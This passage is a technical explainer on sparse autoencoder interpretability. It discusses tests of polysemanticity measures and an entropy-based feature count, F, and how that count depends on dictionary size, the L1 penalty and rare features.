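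P can't be computed for real networks because their concepts aren't known. Mencattini and colleagues tested whether nine common measures of autoencoder quality behave as P should. A measure passes if it shows lower polysemanticity in autoencoders with more active latents and higher error. No measure clearly passed, and a popular score based on automatic explanations moved in the wrong direction for 89% of the pairs compared. But the theorem is about the purest dictionary possible within each limit, and training may not produce that dictionary. A badly trained autoencoder can have high error, many active latents and very mixed atoms, so a failed test doesn't prove that a measure is poor.

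### Counting features with a sparse code

Another way to choose n would be to increase it until the number of features stops growing. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features in a way that gives little weight to weak and rare latents. They let $p_i$ be latent i's share of the total activation over a data set and compute

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

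F is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares, and much lower if a few of them dominate. In small networks where the interference between features was observable, F correlated with a reference count at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size on a network trained to solve three simple logic tasks. With a strong enough L1 penalty, the feature count F leveled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, F kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting. Whether F levels off therefore depends on the penalty as well as the network. They recommend comparing counts only between networks analyzed with the same settings.

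A plateau in F also doesn't mean that the dictionary is complete. Suppose there are infinitely many features and the i-th has a share proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. The sum in H(p) still converges, and F approaches only 25 as n grows, so F would level off while the dictionary was still missing infinitely many rare features. This calculation is not in the paper.
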